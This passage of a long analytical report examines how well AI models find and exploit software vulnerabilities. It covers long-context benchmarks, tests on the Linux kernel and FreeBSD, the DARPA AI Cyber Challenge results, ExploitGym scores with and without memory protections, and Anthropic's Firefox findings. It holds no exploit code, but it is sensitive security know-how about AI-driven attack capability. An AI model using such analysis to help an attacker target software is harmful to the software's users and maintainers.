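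A model therefore has to read such a codebase in pieces, and may never see the faulty code together with the code that makes it dangerous. Nearly all the code in each piece is irrelevant, and every harmless function is another chance to report a flaw that doesn't exist. A larger context window would reduce the splitting but do little about the false alarms.

### Reading long inputs

In 2024, researchers found that models often overlooked information in the middle of a long input, and that most could use at most about half of their advertised context window. Models have since become much better at simple retrieval. In one demanding test, the model must find the right one among eight similar items hidden in a long text. The first three scores below come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 survey, and the other two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

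| Model | Length of text (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Finding a flaw usually means following a value through several functions and noticing that none of them checks it. This is a different task from looking something up in a long input. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long inputs, but that may be true only of lookup.

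*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much a model's accuracy on long inputs can depend on the task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly at every length up to 28,000 tokens, and at that length it still found the most common words with 90% accuracy. But when it had to track a variable through six steps, its accuracy had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. Larger models show a similar pattern at greater lengths. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), the average score was above 80 for basic retrieval, about 58 for combining information from across a text, and below 49 for tracking whether the text was consistent. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well at 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed when the task itself became harder.

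All of these models are older than Astra. The long-context scores in OpenAI's announcement cover only retrieval, so they don't show whether Astra also got better at the harder operations. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that two open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still used evidence least when it was in the middle of the input, even when the input was only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

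Agents that have to act on what they read also lose accuracy as the input grows. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70% of tasks when the description of their environment was 8,000 tokens long. Accuracy dropped quickly with longer descriptions, and the leading models became two to three times as accurate as the open models that had matched them on short ones. A ranking based on small targets would not have shown that difference.

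Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tried to separate length from the other things that make a long text hard. They used 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and measured three properties of the evidence needed to answer each one:

- Scope is the share of the text that the evidence takes up, S/L, where S is the length of the evidence and L the length of the whole text.
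- Dispersion is (H − S)/(L − S), where H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last.
- Depth is the longest chain of reasoning steps in which each step depends on the one before.

Suppose a flaw in 100,000 tokens of code involves two functions of 500 tokens each. If the functions are adjacent, H equals S and dispersion is 0. If there are 80,200 tokens from the start of the first function to the end of the second, dispersion is 79,200/99,000, or 0.8. The scope is 1% in both cases, but a model that reads one file at a time might see the whole flaw only when the functions are adjacent.

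Qin and colleagues compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length, scope, depth and dispersion. Scores at the 75th percentile were lower by 1.7 percentage points for length, 2.1 for scope, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. Greater length was associated with a drop of 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points when it was scattered. The researchers write in their abstract that performance on scattered evidence "degrades sharply" with length, which seems too strong for a difference of under one point. The effects do add up, though, and models scored 6.5 points higher on questions low in both scope and dispersion than on questions high in both, relative to the normal score for each task. The four models tested were mostly small or cheap, and the questions weren't about code.

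### The same flaw in more code

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, describes the closest thing to a direct test on software. In 2025, Heelan found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He then tested whether OpenAI's o3, with no tools or harness, would find it too.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
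| Lines of code | About 3,300 | About 12,000 |
| Tokens | About 27,000 | About 100,000 |
| Runs that found the flaw | 8 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

If the amount of code made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance 3–4% of the time. The drop is probably real, but with only nine hits in total, the true ratio could be far from eight to one.

The drop also means that o3 would need roughly 30 times as many tokens for an even chance of finding the flaw. It would need about eight runs on the smaller input, totaling 220,000 tokens, and about 69 runs on the larger one, totaling 6.9 million. If Heelan had instead split the larger code into a dozen overlapping pieces and run o3 eight times on each, o3 would have read about 2.6 million tokens.

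This assumes that one of the pieces contains everything needed to understand the flaw. Heelan made sure that the smaller input did by including called functions to exactly the depth this flaw required, which someone searching for an unknown flaw couldn't do. But in the output from the larger input, Heelan found a report of a second, similar flaw that nobody had known about, in code that the smaller test had left out. A larger target can therefore increase the chance of finding some flaw, even if it makes any particular one harder to find.

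o3 is now an old model, and newer ones may lose less as the code grows. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* suggests that this varies between them. Semgrep scored models with F1, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Kimi K3 averaged 0.34, practically the same as GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. On the largest of Semgrep's repositories, Kimi K3's score fell to about 0.06, and further experiments on that repository didn't change the picture. The repositories also differed in ways other than size, so this is weaker evidence about size than Heelan's test, but it is a warning against trusting an average over mostly smaller projects.

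### Whether choosing the code was the hard part

Fort tested small models on flaws that Mythos Preview was credited with finding, but his experiment skipped the search entirely. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle among a few pieces of straw instead of in a haystack.

AISLE built a simple scanner so that no one had to choose which files to check. A cheap model reads every file separately, and the scanner then filters the findings in several rounds, with the ability to search the rest of the code. AISLE ran this over the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings passed the filter. AISLE's staff, with help from coding assistants, reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating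 another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend, including a scan of a second kernel, cost less than $100.

For some flaws, a cheap model can read all the code, so choosing which code to examine is not always hard. But the published detection rates for the flaw credited to Mythos Preview come from three runs per model on a single file of 1,653 lines. AISLE argues that the size of the surrounding directory doesn't matter because the scanner treats each file separately.

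An outside researcher, clearbluejar, tested this in *System Over Model, Tested* by running the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files, or 20,000 lines. Both models found the flaw when they scanned only the faulty file, but both missed it in the first wider run. When clearbluejar repeated the wider run, one model found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and the other model's finding survived the filter in 11 of 14 tries. The first misses were therefore mostly bad luck rather than an effect of size, as one would expect if the model sees only one file at a time.

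The false findings were a bigger problem. One model's wider run ended with 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid. clearbluejar read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw in question. When the same model was given an extra stage to check whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, five of the 30 findings remained. clearbluejar sells a course on building such systems, but has published the results of the runs.

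AISLE concedes that its simple scanner would probably miss many of the harder flaws that its commercial system has found. For these flaws, choosing which piece or pieces of code to examine is likely to be difficult. By AISLE's account, the commercial system found six flaws in curl after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none, which supports AISLE's claim that the harness matters at least as much as the model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) makes the same case, citing new flaws found by Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Neither account shows that a small model in a plain harness can find subtle flaws in a large codebase.

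### Booz Allen's planted flaw and its genuine one

Booz Allen's tests from September 2026 seem to show a much larger effect. The firm gave models two pieces of compiled software without the source code. One was a small program with a planted flaw, which models of every origin found almost every time. The other was a large library in real use, with a genuine, unpublished flaw. Booz Allen reports that all nine leading models it reached through their developers' interfaces scored zero on the library. One examined the right component but judged it safe.

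The two tests differ in the kind of flaw as well as the size of the library. A planted flaw may be more obvious than one that has survived years of use, and Booz Allen calls the genuine one subtle. With only one flaw of each kind, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the size of the library and how much from the subtlety of the flaw. Nine models failing on one flaw is also weaker evidence than nine models failing on nine flaws. If a quarter of the flaws in large libraries were too hard for all nine models, every model would fail a single-flaw test a quarter of the time.

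The numbers are also confusing. Right after reporting the nine zeros, Booz Allen says that Anthropic's leading models did identify the flaw and that Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen never reconciles these statements with the zeros. The report also doesn't explain why eight of the 18 models it ranks have a total of zero for vulnerability research, a score that is supposed to include the planted flaw.

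Booz Allen sells security services and launched a product against AI attackers alongside the report. Scores of zero don't obviously help sell that product, although a gap that is about to close is a good reason to buy defences now. The models also worked without a harness, so the zeros may understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. The zeros are already out of date. In Booz Allen's October update, which covers 30 models, Claude Opus 5 set a new high for identifying flaws in real-world software.

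### False alarms

Even a model that reads each function equally well in a small program and a large one will give less trustworthy reports on the large one. Suppose that a codebase has 100,000 functions and 10 of them are flawed. The model detects 90% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound functions. It will report

10 × 0.90 = 9 true findings

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones

Fewer than one report in a hundred is correct. The same model would look excellent on a benchmark with 10 flawed functions and 10 repaired ones:

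| Functions in total | Flawed | True findings | False findings | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If an expert needed an hour to check each report, checking all the reports in the last row would take about half a year of full-time work and yield nine flaws.

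Some models perform worse than the figures in the example. Fort's six small models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on repaired code. That rate overstates how often they would do so on ordinary functions, because repaired code closely resembles faulty code. ZeroPath's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (2026) found that Opus 4.6 caught at most a quarter of 435 known flaws, each contained in a single function, and raised many false alarms. ZeroPath sells a system meant to reduce false alarms.

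Models can also report fewer flaws and be right more often. In Semgrep's tests, 84% to 91% of most models' findings were correct, but their F1 scores of about 0.34 imply that they found only around a fifth of the flaws. Kimi K3 had a similar F1 score, but only 68% of its findings were correct. Missing four-fifths of the flaws is a serious failure for a defender who wants to fix them all, but it may not matter to an attacker who needs only one way in.

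A system can confirm its findings automatically by trying to produce an input that triggers each flaw in a running copy of the program. Suppose this confirms 80% of the true findings and one in 1,000 of the false ones. The 1,009 reports then shrink to about seven true findings and one false one.

Both of those rates are invented, and the second depends on how the system confirms a finding. A crash is stronger evidence than a second reading by the same model, because the model may repeat its mistake, although clearbluejar's extra stage shows that a second reading can still help. A memory error can crash the program, but a missing permission check may not, so the system needs another way to confirm that flaw.

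Tests of exploitation are somewhat relevant to searching large codebases. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false positives partly to its skill at building exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. A model that scores well on ExploitGym might therefore be more useful on a large codebase, even if it is no better at spotting suspicious code, because people would spend less time checking false reports.

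### Search tools and many agents

Human experts search a large codebase for the places where outside input enters, follow the calls from there, and take notes, without reading all the code first. An agent with a search tool can do the same, and many agents can work on different parts at once. AISLE's scanner is a crude version of this, and it can cover a whole kernel. In OpenAI's tool for programmers, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows, so when a window fills up, it can still recover details that a summary leaves out. On this view, a larger codebase mostly makes the search more expensive.

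Experiments on other long texts partly support this view. *SagaScale* (2026) tested models on questions about complete novels. Accuracy fell as the books got longer, but it fell least when an agent searched the text. However, models that could handle the full length did better when they were given the whole book. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that adding a memory system usually made agents worse at puzzles in which every earlier clue mattered, because the memory dropped some of them.

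Splitting the work should therefore be most effective for finding flaws visible in one file. A flaw that depends on assumptions in two distant parts of the program is harder to find, because an agent has to suspect a connection before it knows what to search for. Larger context windows and better search both help, but the retrieval scores in OpenAI's announcement don't show how much. Finding flaws in changes to existing code is easier, because the change suggests where to look. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge set tasks of this kind as well as searches of whole repositories.

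### An experiment that could settle it

Evaluators could measure the effect of codebase size by giving the same model the same flaw in just its function, then in the whole file, the directory and the repository. Heelan's test did this for one flaw at two sizes. Qin and colleagues recommend a similar design for long texts, changing only the text around the evidence.

A convincing test would need dozens of flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, some confined to one file and others spread across several. It would also need the repaired version of each program, so that evaluators could count false alarms. Evaluators would have to run the test with two token budgets, one fixed and one that grows in proportion to the code. Under the fixed budget, the model would read a larger codebase less thoroughly, and its hit rate could fall for that reason alone. If the hit rate stayed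 level under the growing budget, size would mainly add to the cost of finding flaws. If it still fell, a high score on small targets would overstate what the model can do on large ones, even for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

The number of runs is a practical obstacle. Evaluators would need about 550 runs at each size to reliably distinguish a hit rate of 8% from one of 4%. Models that find the flaw more often than o3 did would need far fewer runs, so the experiment has probably become easier to carry out since 2025, at least for the smaller sizes.

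## What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed, and how its systems fared afterwards

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has run two contests for cyber reasoning systems, machines that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the second contest, which ended in August 2025, seven AI-based systems worked on the same set of real programs, some very large. All seven teams then published their systems, so others can see how well they worked after the contest.

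### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA ran its first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, before useful language models existed. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the later AI Cyber Challenge, explains that each system had to exploit flaws in its opponents' programs and repair its own, using only the compiled programs. But the organisers had written those programs for the contest, and the programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system with seven basic services, whereas Linux has hundreds.

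Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It then played against human teams in the hacking contest at DEF CON, a yearly security conference, and finished last, even though that contest used the same simplified system as the one Mayhem had won. ForAllSecure later adapted Mayhem to ordinary software and sold it as a testing product to customers including the US defence department.

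### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025, with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A semifinal in 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven. In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours, and their makers were not allowed to intervene. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), three unscored rounds let the teams rehearse before the final.

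Most of what follows comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues, a different group from the one that built Cybench. They had the organisers' full records. Some of them built finalist systems, including the winner, and others helped run the contest, so they are not impartial.

The organisers scored 48 tasks from 24 open-source projects. The smallest project, libexif, has 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million. In 16 tasks, each system had 12 hours to search a whole repository. In the other 32, it had six hours to examine a recent change to the code. Any flaw counted in the whole-repository tasks, but in the others a flaw counted only if the change had introduced it or made it reachable (lkmidas, 2025).

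The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of which they wrote by hand. They modelled these flaws on past vulnerabilities but didn't copy them, so that a model couldn't recall the answer. Eight tasks had no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could find genuine ones.

All the tasks used OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source projects. It tests them by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail. For each project, OSS-Fuzz supplies build instructions and a set of entry points, small programs that each pass an input to one part of the code.

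The systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch: a repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a report of a suspected flaw is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: linking the findings that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers wanted the points to reflect how much each submission helps a project's developers. A patch solves the problem, while a proof shows that it exists but leaves the developers to write the repair. A wrong bundle wastes the developers' time, so teams lost points for it. Proofs, patches and verdicts were also worth less the later they were submitted, falling to half their value at the deadline.

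A system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score for the task. The loss was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. A team could therefore guess a fair amount without losing much of its score.

Most systems looked for flaws in two ways at once. In one, a language model helped a fuzzer, for example by writing starting inputs in a format the program would accept. In the other, a model read the code, listed suspicious places, and tried to write an input that triggered a flaw in each. The two methods shared their results, so a failed attempt by the model could still give the fuzzer a useful starting point. The systems developed patches in a loop in which a model proposed a repair, and the system rebuilt the program and checked that the input no longer triggered the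 flaw. Almost all of them then ran the project's own tests.

### What the systems found and repaired

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports a large improvement from the semifinal to the final. DARPA first announced lower percentages for the final because it had wrongly counted 70 planted flaws instead of 63.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
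|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

Most of the improvement was in finding flaws. The last row rose much less than the others, though it is approximate because some systems patched flaws they had not proved.

The conditions also differed between the two rounds. AIxCC lists the Linux kernel among the semifinal's five projects, and the kernel is several times the size of anything in the final. In the semifinal, a system could patch only flaws it had itself proved, and it ran in a much more restricted environment. The organisers dropped both restrictions for the final. Better models surely helped, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the easier conditions.

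The 86% is also the combined result of seven systems. Team Atlanta, which won, submitted 43 correct proofs, some of which may have been for genuine flaws instead of planted ones, so its system found at most 68% of the planted flaws. An attacker could also run several systems, since all seven are public, but would have to pay to run each one.

The 54 flaws can't all be credited to language models either. Zhang and colleagues compared the systems with ordinary fuzzing on many processors at once, without any language model. The systems found 22 flaws that this baseline missed, so the older technique could also have found the other 32, about 60% of the total. This overlap was partly deliberate, because the organisers included some easy flaws to test patching. The 22 flaws that the baseline missed are better evidence of what the models added. One team, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, used little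 besides ordinary fuzzing and language models, and found several flaws that fuzzing alone did not.

The final scores say surprisingly little about which system was best at finding flaws:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
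| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

(The totals include a few points for verdicts.) The team 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth, near the bottom of the overall ranking, but it was second in points for proofs, with 88% as many as the winner. Someone worried about attackers would care about the proofs column. The team says it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches.

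Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in total scores to whether the systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori scored almost nothing in the later phases. After Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory early on, the system produced only proofs of a single flaw, over 1,200 of them. Even Team Atlanta's system failed unnoticed on every task from one of the Java projects.

DARPA advertises an average cost of about $152 per "competition task", which AIxCC's slides define more narrowly as the cost of one successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle. The slides also give total spending as $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But Zhang and colleagues' data contain only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, so the $152 average probably includes duplicates such as Lacrosse's.

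Dividing a team's spending by the number of flaws it proved gives a better figure for comparison with other ways of finding flaws. That figure is about $2,400 for Team Atlanta and $1,000 for 42-b3yond-6ug, including whatever they spent on patches. These are still low prices for a vulnerability in widely used software, though higher than $152. Less than a quarter of the total spending went on language models, and the rest paid for ordinary computing.

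Patches can also pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard patching agents, one of them Claude Code, on the contest's flaws and reviewed the patches by hand. Between 38% and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two highest-scoring systems did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were still wrong. A crash is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a passed check is of a correct patch, so the contest's figures for finding flaws are more reliable than an automatic count of patches would be.

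### Planted flaws and genuine ones

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had known about, and every team found at least one. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues count 25, in ten projects, and a later account by the Open Source Security Foundation, as summarised by daily.dev, gives 27. CyberScoop reports that 12 of DARPA's 18 were in Java programs and six were in C programs, and that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws.

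The systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, but their success rate on genuine flaws is unknown because nobody knows how many the 24 projects contained. They may have found most of the genuine flaws reachable from the entry points, or only a small fraction.

The genuine flaws also seem to have been of limited use to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues list ten in C programs, two of which were buffer overflows, the type of memory error behind many serious exploits. Most of the flaws in Java programs made the program run out of memory or a similar resource. That can crash a service, which is sometimes useful to an attacker, but it doesn't normally give the attacker control.

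In *AIxCC curl details*, a blog post from October 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, reviewed the six flaws that the organisers had planted in it. Three were nearly the same mistake, each in the code for an invented protocol. He called all six "rather straight forward" and suspected that many existing tools would find them. He thought the harder part might have been dealing with all the other suspected problems that such tools report.

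But no team proved two of those three nearly identical flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, an input had to pass through encryption or similar calculations to reach the faulty code, and the models kept getting these calculations wrong. Stenberg was judging how easy the mistake was to see, whereas the systems had to trigger it. A model that only reviews code might therefore have scored better on curl than the finalists did.

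Stenberg was also puzzled by a fifth curl task that listed no vulnerabilities. It was apparently one of eight tasks with no planted flaws, which tested only whether systems could find genuine ones. Such tasks are valuable because they address one of the critics' complaints about benchmarks, that the model always knows there is something to find. In the tasks about recent changes, however, a system could have used the size of the change to tell whether it contained a planted flaw. Changes with one were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without were all longer than 3,000. There's no sign that any system did this.

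### Whole repositories, recent changes and project size

The systems found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Fifteen were in tasks about a recent change, where the change itself is a hint, and seven were in whole-repository tasks. That is half of the 30 flaws planted in recent changes, but only about a fifth of the 33 planted in whole repositories. In slides from a DEF CON talk, o2lab, the All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain team, lists the search space of whole-repository tasks among the difficulties it faced.

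But the comparison exaggerates the value of the hint. The organisers put many of the deliberately easy flaws into whole-repository tasks. In shadowsocks, for example, they planted five that a fuzzer could find. Those flaws could not count among the 22, however well the systems performed. A fair comparison would need flaws of equal difficulty in both kinds of task.

The contest provides limited evidence about how project size affects the systems' performance. The 24 projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines, but half had fewer than about 120,000 and only Wireshark had more than a million. Any conclusion about very large codebases therefore rests on one program, and Zhang and colleagues give no success rates by size. DARPA says the systems analysed 54 million lines, but the projects add up to only about 9.6 million, so DARPA's figure apparently counts a project again for every task it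 appeared in, which was seven for Wireshark.

Data from Zhang and colleagues show that a large project can break the system analysing it. Wireshark took about eight minutes to build and came with 47 entry points, which together took up over 20 gigabytes. One Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space for compiled files, and Zhang and colleagues think this task is the most likely reason Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring. Size also hindered repairs. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and in one case building Wireshark used up most of that time. One of the team's agents could repair the same flaw when Zhang and colleagues ran it under laboratory conditions.

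The flaws that the systems failed to find or patch for other reasons were often in smaller projects. Several teams detected the seven flaws in Apache POI, which has 433,000 lines, but no team patched any of them. In PDFBox, which has 167,000 lines, no team triggered four of the flaws, partly because easier flaws reached through the same entry point kept stopping the program first. So in this contest a project's size mostly determined how much computing and engineering it needed, which fits the evidence from AISLE's scanner. The contest wasn't designed to test whether flaws in large projects are also harder for a model to *recognise*.

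### Using the systems after the contest

More than six months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the code that the seven teams had published. They concluded that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". They found three reasons:

- The systems depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not analyse a new project without that infrastructure.
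- Each team had built its own version of the same basic services, such as tracking how much its models were spending, and would have to keep it up to date alone.
- Nobody could take a good component out of one system and use it in another without rewriting it.

"Largely unusable" is somewhat strong, because Chin and colleagues' own comparison lists four teams that had since released a local version of their system or instructions for running it locally. Atlantis's team was not among them.

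Chin and colleagues then built a common framework and moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts into it. They replaced the connections to the contest's cloud and scoring system and left out some secondary components, but hardly changed the methods for finding flaws. Each part took between one and just over four person-days to move. Some of the researchers were on the team that built Atlantis, so others would probably need longer.

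Chin and colleagues ran the resulting version of Atlantis on eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to almost two million lines of code. Each project got 24 hours on part of a single machine and at most $50 of language model use. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. By the time the paper was written, the projects' maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet replied about the other six. Language models for all eight projects together cost at most $400, compared with the $29,400 Team Atlanta spent on them in the final, out of a total of $103,300.

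The teams have had more success using their systems themselves. After the contest, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 by March 2026 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and DARPA paid out $830,000. The daily.dev summary credits the Fuzzing Brain system with 62 flaws in 26 projects, some of which may be among the 83.

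The teams had to change their systems to get these results. The contest versions were built to find planted flaws and send data to a scoring program, while maintainers need reports they can read. Trail of Bits built a completely new system for medical device software because it had to work from compiled programs. People also chose the targets and dealt with the maintainers. The 83 flaws therefore show what experts can do with these techniques, whereas in the contest the systems worked alone for 143 hours. The language models had also improved since the contest, and there is no count of the searches that found nothing.

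Adoption by others has been slow. Theori, which sells its system, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators it approached trusted their own security staff, and others wanted to try the system but couldn't get permission. These reasons have little to do with how well the technology works, and attackers don't need permission to use it.

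The contest's techniques therefore carried over to new targets, but the complete systems mostly did not. This makes the final ranking hard to use as a forecast, because it depended mainly on which systems kept running in a cloud that no longer exists. Atlantis found new bugs without most of the engineering that had kept it running there. The published counts can't show whether the higher-scoring teams went on to find more genuine flaws, because the teams chose different projects and spent different amounts of time on them.

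### What the contest can and can't show about attacks

AIxCC tested defensive work. To prove a flaw existed, a system only had to make the program misbehave, often with sanitizers switched on to catch the error. An attacker usually has to turn the flaw into an exploit as well, which even Mythos Preview managed in fewer than a fifth of ExploitGym's cases. The finalists didn't have to write exploits, break into a network, move between machines or avoid detection. The older Cyber Grand Challenge was closer to an attack because its systems had to exploit flaws while their opponents repaired them, but its programs were artificial.

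The entry points were another large advantage. They specified which parts of the code to test and how to pass an input to them, and the project's developers or the organisers had already made sure that the program could be built. The organisers originally prepared 53 tasks, but no team scored on the five that lacked entry points, so the contest provides no evidence about programs without them. Chin and colleagues' framework has the same limitation, because it works only with projects that have been set up for OSS-Fuzz. Much of the software that companies run isn't set up this way, and outsiders often can't see its source code.

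In other ways, the contest may have understated what the systems could do for an attacker. Patches and bundles earned far more points than proofs, so the teams put much of their effort into work that an attacker can skip. An attacker also has no six-hour deadline. Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their language-model budget, and the models they used are now more than a year out of date.

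## Does success carry over to finished products such as Firefox and curl?

DARPA's contest used real projects, but the competing systems worked on builds prepared for testing. A finished product, the version people install, is harder to attack. Programmers and security researchers have usually searched it for years, so fewer easy flaws are left. It also runs with protections meant to stop attackers from exploiting the flaws that remain. A model can be good at finding flaws but bad at getting past these protections, or the reverse.

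### What protections do to a score

A browser has several layers of protection, and an exploit that works when testers remove one may only crash the browser people actually use. Some protections make the layout of a program's memory unpredictable, so an exploit can't rely on knowing where anything is. Others, called sandboxes, confine part of a program, so an attacker who takes over that part still can't reach the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a single serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, and that attackers generally have to combine several.

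The results for all seven models that Wang and colleagues tested on ExploitGym show how much the standard protections matter:

| Model | Successes, protections off | Still successful, protections on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
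| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The better a model did without protections, the larger the share of its exploits that still worked with them, so no single divisor fits all the models. Dividing by 3.5 is right for Mythos Preview, but it would predict about four exploits for Opus 4.6, which had none. The numbers in the third column may be slightly too low, because the researchers didn't retry cases that a model had failed, and some of those failures were probably bad luck.

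Protections also widened the relative gap between the two leading models. GPT-5.5 had 76% as many successes as Mythos Preview without protections and 47% as many with them. On V8, Mythos Preview led 38 to 27 without protections and 17 to 3 with them. On the Linux kernel, though, GPT-5.5 was ahead in both settings.

Mythos Preview is also far ahead on ExploitBench, which always leaves V8's protections on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model used 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, with six attempts per flaw, three of them with extra prompting. They work at Anthropic, but the benchmark's developers verified the results.

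Percentages from the two benchmarks are not comparable. In the main ExploitBench test, Mythos Preview succeeded on 44% of the V8 flaws with protections on. On ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws, it succeeded on 21% with protections off, which should be easier. Two other differences between the benchmarks evidently outweigh the effect of the protections. ExploitBench gives the model the fix for each flaw, which ExploitGym withholds by default. Epoch AI also notes that ExploitBench's flaws are ones that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable. ExploitGym does not filter its flaws this way.

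Cheng and colleagues compare even the top step of ExploitBench to taking control of just one browser tab.

### Firefox

Anthropic's work on Firefox began as an attempt to build a harder benchmark, because by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym. The company assembled a set of old Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.6 reproduced many of them. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, Anthropic then had it search the current version of Firefox for flaws that nobody had reported.

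In two weeks, Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. So in this case, a model that did well on old flaws also found new ones in one of the most heavily tested open-source programs.

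It was much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, giving the model five attempts at each of 50 crashes. The model produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts (72%) and gained partial control in another 29.

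| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 22 | 271 in one release |
| High severity | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
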